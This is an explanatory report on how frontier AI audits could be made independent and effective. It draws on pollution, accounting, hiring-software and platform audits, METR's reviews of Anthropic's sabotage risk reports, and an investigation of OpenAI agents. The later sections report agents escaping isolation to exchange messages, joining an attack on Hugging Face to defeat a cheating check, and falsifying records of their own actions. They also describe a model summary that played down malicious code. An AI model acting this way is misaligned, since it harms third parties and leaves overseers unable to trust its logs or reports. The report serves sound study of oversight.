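An auditor who repeats Larkfield's tests and finds a fault still has to be willing to report it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, hires her firm one year at a time, and the firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year on the job. She discovers that managers cut short a promised safety test. If she reports this, there is a 40 per cent chance that Larkfield will switch to a rival and her firm will lose five years of profit, or $1.5 million. The average cost of honesty is therefore

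0.4 × $1.5 million = $600,000

If she keeps quiet, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will find out and the firm will lose $10 million in penalties and other business. Silence therefore costs the firm only $200,000 on average, so a firm that cared just about money would keep quiet.

A legislature can change this in two ways. If someone other than Larkfield chooses the auditor, her firm loses nothing by reporting the fault. If someone rechecks enough of her work to raise the chance of discovery above 6 per cent, silence costs the firm more than reporting. Illinois does neither, and although it forbids fees that depend on the result, the hope of next year's contract can have much the same effect.

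The evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from older industries. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

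Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve the term "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they examine. By their definition, Illinois requires second-party, not third-party, audits.

### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | Who receives the full report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
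| Developer pays, as in Illinois | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Licensed verifier, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | The developer, by hiring another; the government, by revoking the licence | The developer and the government |
| Pooled fund with assignment | A public body, perhaps by lot | All developers, through a levy | The public body | The developer and the public body |
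| Public inspector, as in the EU | The authority | Taxpayers | The authority | The authority |

A licensed verifier risks losing its licence if it does poor work, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed firm. Only the last two arrangements take that choice away. A pooled fund would also let private specialists do the work, so the government would not have to recruit them all itself.

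The levy could be small. If ten developers each had $5 billion in yearly revenue, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $50 million, enough for 50 audits at $1 million each. Running the fund would be harder than financing it. A developer that could not choose its auditor might be assigned an incompetent one, so it would need a way to object to an assignment, but not a veto. The body that assigns auditors would also be an obvious target for lobbying.

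Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could also pay auditors, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That incentive ends at the policy limit. An insurer that would pay at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $500 million or $50 billion, and the laws on frontier models mainly address disasters on the larger scale. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular arrangement because so little evidence compares them. The best evidence comes from factories in India.

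### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required private pollution audits of high-risk factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

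Nobody trusted the audit results. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly put about half of the factories under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

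- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

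Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules. Of the audits there, 29 per cent had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Such false reports were 80 per cent less common under the new rules.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing the firms' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

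About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research centre to which all four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Almost all of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator seldom closed a factory or cut off its electricity unless its pollution was many times the limit, so these factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

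The experiment could not separate the effects of the four parts, but reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and factories pay a fixed price. India's national rules on environmental audits, which took effect on 29 August 2025 according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, also provide for random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* cautions that the rules' success will depend partly on whether auditors have enough capacity and independence.

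### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's audits were unreliable despite rules that looked strict, so AI audit laws that rely on similar safeguards could fail in the same way. The experiment also suggests that honest reports change behaviour when an official reads them and can impose a serious penalty. Illinois is weak on both points because its reports are redacted and its fines are small.

The rechecks are harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. An AI inspector could likewise confirm that outside biologists had nine days for their tests, or rerun 100 attempts to break into a simulated hospital network. But two honest assessors could disagree about whether a safety threshold is low enough, and a bonus for agreeing with the rechecker would then reward them for predicting the rechecker's opinion. Accuracy bonuses therefore suit compliance audits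 much better than adequacy assessments.

The market for AI audits is also much smaller. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms were auditing hundreds of factories. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few firms able to audit them, so a random draw might include only three firms, one with a conflict of interest. An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works, whereas a pollution auditor spent about a day at a factory on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. A public body could assign an AI auditor for three years and bar the developer from dismissing the auditor during that time.

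A small market does have one advantage. With ten audits a year, an inspector could afford to recheck parts of every one.

### What financial auditing learned from Enron

Before Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen would have lost both fees if it had lost the client, and it was auditing some work that it had helped design as a consultant. An AI evaluator that helped a developer write its safety framework would also be reviewing its own work if it later audited the developer against that framework.

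Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It limited the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the reform mostly raised the chance that someone would notice bad work.

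PCAOB inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they look risky. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not have enough evidence for the opinion it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
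| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Part of this apparent success may come from more lenient inspectors. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. On the earlier trend, the combined rate for the first four firms would have been 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, but it was 8 per cent. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the new board to drop some findings, but calls this speculation because the process is secret.

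In October the PCAOB's staff reported that audits had improved at a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026). More lenient inspectors would also find fewer faults, but deficiency rates were already falling before the new board took over. Across all inspected firms, the rate fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2024 (Ohio Society of CPAs, *PCAOB report notes significant audit improvement across largest accounting firms*, 2025). Inspectors still found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

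A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The distinction is valid, although the center represents the audit profession and has an interest in making it.

Investors' reactions provide better evidence that inspection matters. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* compared companies that came under PCAOB oversight at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under oversight, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This measures trust rather than accuracy, though investors stood to lose money if their trust was misplaced.

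Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The PCAOB has to publish a report on every inspection, which is how outsiders noticed the suspicious improvement. An AI equivalent should have the same duty, and it would need a budget that officials could not easily cut after it criticised a powerful company.

### Who could do the work in 2026

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it does not sell audits.

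Other, smaller organizations include SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and Transluce, which emphasises tests of the model's internal workings. AVERI, where Brundage works, promotes auditing and led the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels. In December 2025 these three, METR and four other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Many of the Assurance Levels paper's co-authors work for organizations that could gain business or influence from compulsory audits, which is a reason to treat their optimism about such audits with some care.

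Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for AI assessment organizations. But even an evaluator funded entirely by donations would depend on developers, because they decide who may test the next model before release. Brundage and colleagues say this dependence can put evaluators under implicit pressure to soften their findings. Confidential contracts also often limit what evaluators may publish. A legal right of access would therefore protect evaluators' independence as much as a new source of money would. The Illinois law provides only part of this protection, since it gives an auditor access once hired but lets the developer hire a different one the following year.

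Accounting firms have far more staff and long experience of checking records, but they have their own commercial ties to developers. In 2024 PwC agreed to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and to become its largest customer. If PwC wanted to audit OpenAI under the Illinois law, someone would have to decide whether a reseller's income counts as a financial interest in the developer. It should, because PwC would earn less if its audit discouraged customers from buying the product.

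Conventional security auditors could also staff these audits, and some leading developers already hire them. They can check who has access to a building or a server. Fewer can judge whether a model's weights are safe from theft or whether an attacker could manipulate the model.

#### Ties that are not financial

Auditors can also lose their independence by befriending the people they audit. In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, pointed out that evaluators who go to staff drinks on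 Fridays will find it harder to criticise the company.

A rule about who pays the auditor would not prevent conflicts of interest when people move between jobs at developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for moves in either direction. These would help, but they would also shrink an already small pool of candidates, so a legislature might begin with a one-year wait and lengthen it as the profession grows.

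### Competence and certification

Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for each role on the development team, because a team cannot audit work that none of its members understands. This is probably too demanding for a compliance audit, where much of the work is comparing records with promises, but it is a sensible rule for an adequacy assessment.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or know the field of AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify these skills. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different specialisms, since someone who is good at assessing a bank's AI may know little about social media.

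Regulators can certify individuals or accredit organizations. For frontier models, accreditation matters more, because no one person is likely to know enough about biology, hacking, security and company management. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialisms.

Some interviewees doubted that certification would make assessments much more effective. Their doubt is justified, because an exam can show that auditors are able to find faults but not that they will report them. The false pollution reports in Gujarat came from certified auditors.

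### Liability

The threat of a lawsuit also gives auditors a financial reason to report problems, but it could make audits unaffordable. Suppose an auditor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay for a disaster that costs $10 billion. Her expected liability is $1 million, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect some audits to cost in total. This helps explain why the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers broad immunity.

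A legislature could instead treat false statements about an auditor's work differently from mistaken predictions. An auditor who writes that she interviewed five biologists when she interviewed none should be liable, because she could easily have told the truth. One who followed good methods and honestly judged a threshold to be safe should be protected if that judgement turns out to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues similarly want to protect only auditors who follow established best practices. This condition would be difficult to apply at first, since the field has few established practices, and courts would have to rely on what other experts considered reasonable.

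### Whether a mandate should wait

Opponents of an early mandate argue that requiring audits before there are enough competent auditors will produce worthless audits. Developers would need an auditor's signature by a deadline, and new firms would form to sell them one. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, acknowledge that creating demand for audits can encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work.

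Supporters reply that few people will train as auditors unless someone is required to hire them. Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed saw regulation as important to the profession's growth, although they also expected market demand. Voluntary demand has so far supported only a few small groups.

If a mandate required a team of eight to spend six months a year auditing each of ten developers, the audits would take the equivalent of about 40 full-time staff. METR and Apollo Research together had between 36 and 70 staff in January, so they could not do all the audits and continue their research. But much of a compliance audit is reading records and interviewing staff, which accountants and security auditors could do alongside a few specialists. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably already cover most developers at the lower levels of assurance, but not at the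 highest.

The numbers therefore support adopting a requirement now for compliance audits to start in a year or two, and phasing in adequacy assessments as more specialists become available. Waiting for the profession to mature before requiring any audits would probably delay them for a long time.

An audit mandate does not by itself create good auditors. Gujarat's mandate produced dozens of audit firms, and for years many of them sold false reports for less than an honest audit would have cost. Legislators should decide who assigns, pays and rechecks auditors before the first contracts begin, because firms whose business depends on pleasing clients will oppose any later change.

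## What audits have found and changed

The Gujarat experiment is unusual because researchers measured whether better audits made factories pollute less. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI audits. The nearest evidence comes from New York City's audits of hiring software, the EU's audits of very large online platforms, and a few outside assessments of frontier models.

### Hiring software in New York City

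New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to score or screen applicants must have it audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". If a tool selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 complies with the law and can keep using the tool.

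#### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the survey said it did not apply to them. When an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues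 call "null compliance".

Interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in *Auditing Work* (2024) help explain how the law became so easy to avoid. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data because employers usually rent the software from vendors, and the law places no duties on vendors.

Employers also had a good reason not to publish their audits, because a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use a low ratio as evidence against them. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, and the city relied on complaints from applicants, who had little chance of knowing that an audit was missing. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have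 stopped using the tool.

#### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. People in the audit industry had told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. If they were right, the published audits made the market look better than it was.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) reported results from a larger collection that looked worse. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53 per cent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are closer than they seem, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. So the audits did find possible discrimination, at least where employers published them.

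The ratios themselves are less reliable than they look. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 28 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.93. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be

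(28 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.62

Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst-case assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

Some audits could not have detected problems. At least one auditor tested a tool on randomly generated scores, which are unrelated to how the tool treats people. Another declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

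#### The Comptroller checks the checkers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff found one problem in what 32 companies had posted, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department responsible.

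The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. These changes are sensible, but the law would still let an employer keep using a biased tool.

There is much less evidence that the audits helped applicants. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Nobody knows whether hiring in New York became fairer, because the employers with the worst results had the most reason not to publish them.

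### Very large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies far less discretion to decide that they are exempt. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines count as very large. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires their providers to undergo an independent audit at least once a year "at their own expense". The audit covers duties such as handling complaints, explaining recommendations and reducing systemic risks. The provider chooses the auditor, as in Illinois.

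Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Auditors give an opinion on each duty and another on the whole service. The shares below are from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers the first two rounds of audits.

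| Opinion on a duty | What it means | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | The service complied | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor recommends improvements | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | It did not comply | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions sound much harsher because a single failed duty makes the opinion on the whole service negative. In the second round, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive one. Gjorgjiev (2026) notes that Temu and XNXX were also due to publish audits but had not done so.

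These results show that auditors paid by the company do sometimes report faults, though most of the faults were fairly small and specific. The most common, found in 43 per cent of the second-round reports, was not promptly telling people who report illegal content what the service has decided and how they can challenge the decision.

#### Did the platforms improve?

The fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 per cent is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of better compliance because the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. For example, a service might fail 11 of 100 duties one year. If the Commission began investigating five of those 11 the next year and the auditor declined to give an opinion on them, the negative share would drop to 6 of 95, or about 6 per cent, even if the service had fixed nothing. The second round also included four new services,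 and KPMG, which counted the opinions, sells these audits.

Some of the improvement is probably real. In the second round, no service failed its duties on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. Several services added contact points and more languages, often halfway through the year under audit. But more services failed duties on handling complaints and dealing with repeated misuse. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the audits, because the Commission had also sent 58 information requests and opened 15 investigations by the time of KPMG's study.

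#### How the auditors worked

The DSA's most ambitious duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create for matters such as public health and elections. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a process and had documented it. For example, a platform must assess the risks before it introduces a feature that could have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature lacked an assessment it should have had.

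The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) likewise criticises auditors' reluctance to interpret the law, and notes that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. Auditors also described their methods so vaguely that readers often could not tell what evidence they had used. The Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares audit reports on eight platforms for one narrow duty, letting influencers label paid content, and finds that auditors documented it in very different ways. Readers therefore can't safely compare platforms' results.

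Nobody had told the auditors how much risk is too much, so most of them judged the paperwork. An adequacy assessor of a frontier model would face the same problem of not knowing how much risk to accept.

#### The auditor X replaced

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risk. X had claimed, for instance, to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X treated this policy purely as a safeguard and had not examined the risks it might create.

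X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating it and might interpret the rules differently. For the second round, X hired BDO. An industry group whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises auditors that in many cases they should not give an opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this advice, so its audit did not repeat the earlier negative opinions. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion, but according to KPMG this was because of the number of open investigations, and BDO had found no failure on any single duty.

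The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. An auditor should therefore state what she examined, but this hardly justifies saying nothing. As a result, auditors say nothing about the platforms with the most serious suspected problems. The Commission has let the practice continue. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches of transparency duties, after an investigation begun before FTI's audit. The investigation into X's handling of systemic risk was still open.

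#### ChatGPT

Neither of the first two audit rounds included ChatGPT. The 25 services with an audit duty in 2025 were 23 platforms and two search engines, which the Commission had designated in 2023 or 2024. ChatGPT's search feature has more than enough users to be designated. Those services designated in 2024 that published a first audit did so in late 2025, so if the Commission designated ChatGPT in 2026, its first audit would probably not appear until 2027. The auditor would examine matters such as risk assessments and complaints, and would have no particular reason to test whether the model can hack into a hospital's systems.

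### METR's reviews of developers' risk reports

No law has yet forced a frontier developer to undergo an audit, so the findings to date come from assessments that developers agreed to. The best documented are by METR, which has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so that METR could judge whether the public version hid anything important.

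Anthropic again shared an unredacted report when METR reviewed its sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as generally clear, with some places that needed more analysis. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR (2026) published its comments on both versions, so readers can see what Anthropic changed after outside review. Few audit laws require reviewers to publish comments on both versions, though this requirement would be easy to add.

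METR was much more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

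METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. Anthropic's conclusion turned out to be defensible, but its published argument had not established it, and an assessor who asked only whether the model was safe would have missed this. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and again published an updated review beside the original.

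METR has also tried a broader assessment, covering one month, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might run without authorisation. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such statements help protect readers, who cannot judge redactions for themselves.

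All of this depends on the developer remaining willing. Anthropic published its next risk report, in August 2026, without an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one but had not.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The most detailed outside examination of a frontier developer so far followed the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

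#### What they found

OpenAI had been testing its models on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate by leaving messages in a system they used to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

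Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Press accounts had said the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to generate the answers within hours of meeting. They believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

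Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments. An auditor of AI agents may therefore have to check whether the logs are genuine, even when the company provided them in good faith.

#### Access, and what they could not establish

The three investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first and came from agents that had used the main message board. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping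 models reveals a deeper problem*). If the investigation had ended on the second day, the public would have received a substantially different account.

METR had already set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require, as The Decoder summarises. Even after six days, the investigators were well short of it:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
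| --- | --- |
| Every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; how training produced the behaviour was out of scope |

OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not say whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

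Most transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Sol had itself taken part in the attack. One of its summaries described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious. The investigators caught this, but they could not rule out that Sol had misled them elsewhere. Auditors will often need AI to read records on this scale, and it would be safer to use a model from another developer, at least for a second opinion.

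#### What they could publish

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, although their private report had more than 100. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

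METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to do the analysis. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company admitted it was unaware of the attack for about a week and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Jackson and Ford list three of these signals: an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on 5 July set off a security investigation.

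OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely and isolates models better during tests. It also announced a brief pause in training. These changes are larger than any that followed METR's earlier reviews, but the incident itself was probably the main reason for them. The researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

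An earlier warning had less effect. Wijk and colleagues cite METR's pilot study of the four companies, including OpenAI. The study had found by May that agents on hard tasks often broke their constraints and acted deceptively. Two months later, OpenAI gave thousands of agents very hard tasks, and its monitoring did not alert the staff running the test.

### What the more effective audits had in common

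In the cases where something changed, the examiners had evidence beyond what the organization under review had prepared for them. The Comptroller's staff called the hotline themselves and repeated the city's checks. METR compared Anthropic's survey with its own tests. Wijk and colleagues asked for transcripts that OpenAI had not originally selected. Most DSA auditors, by contrast, compared a platform's documents with one another, and their recommendations led mainly to better documents.

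The effective examiners also reported faults precise enough to fix, such as a misrouted call or a miscounted answer. Precision was not sufficient, however. FTI's findings about X were also precise, but X ignored them because the Commission did not make it act. In Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those that a regulator was likely to punish. Anthropic revised its reports without any such threat, which suggests that publicity is enough to get a modest correction from a cooperative developer. There is no example yet of a developer cancelling or delaying a release because an outside reviewer disagreed with it.

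Where little changed, the organization being examined usually controlled a part of the process that it should not have. Employers in New York decided whether the law applied to them. X chose a new auditor after a bad report. OpenAI set the dates that investigators could examine, so nobody outside the company has checked what happened before or after those dates.

These are only a few cases, and many of the changes are just promises or revised documents. Gujarat is the only case in which anyone measured the harm itself. Still, the cases help to predict how the new audit laws will work. Illinois avoids New York City's worst mistake, which was to make the audit requirement depend on how heavily a manager relies on a score. Illinois uses a developer's computing power and revenue instead, which are much harder to argue about. But a developer in Illinois that receives a critical report can hire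 a different auditor the next year, as X did.
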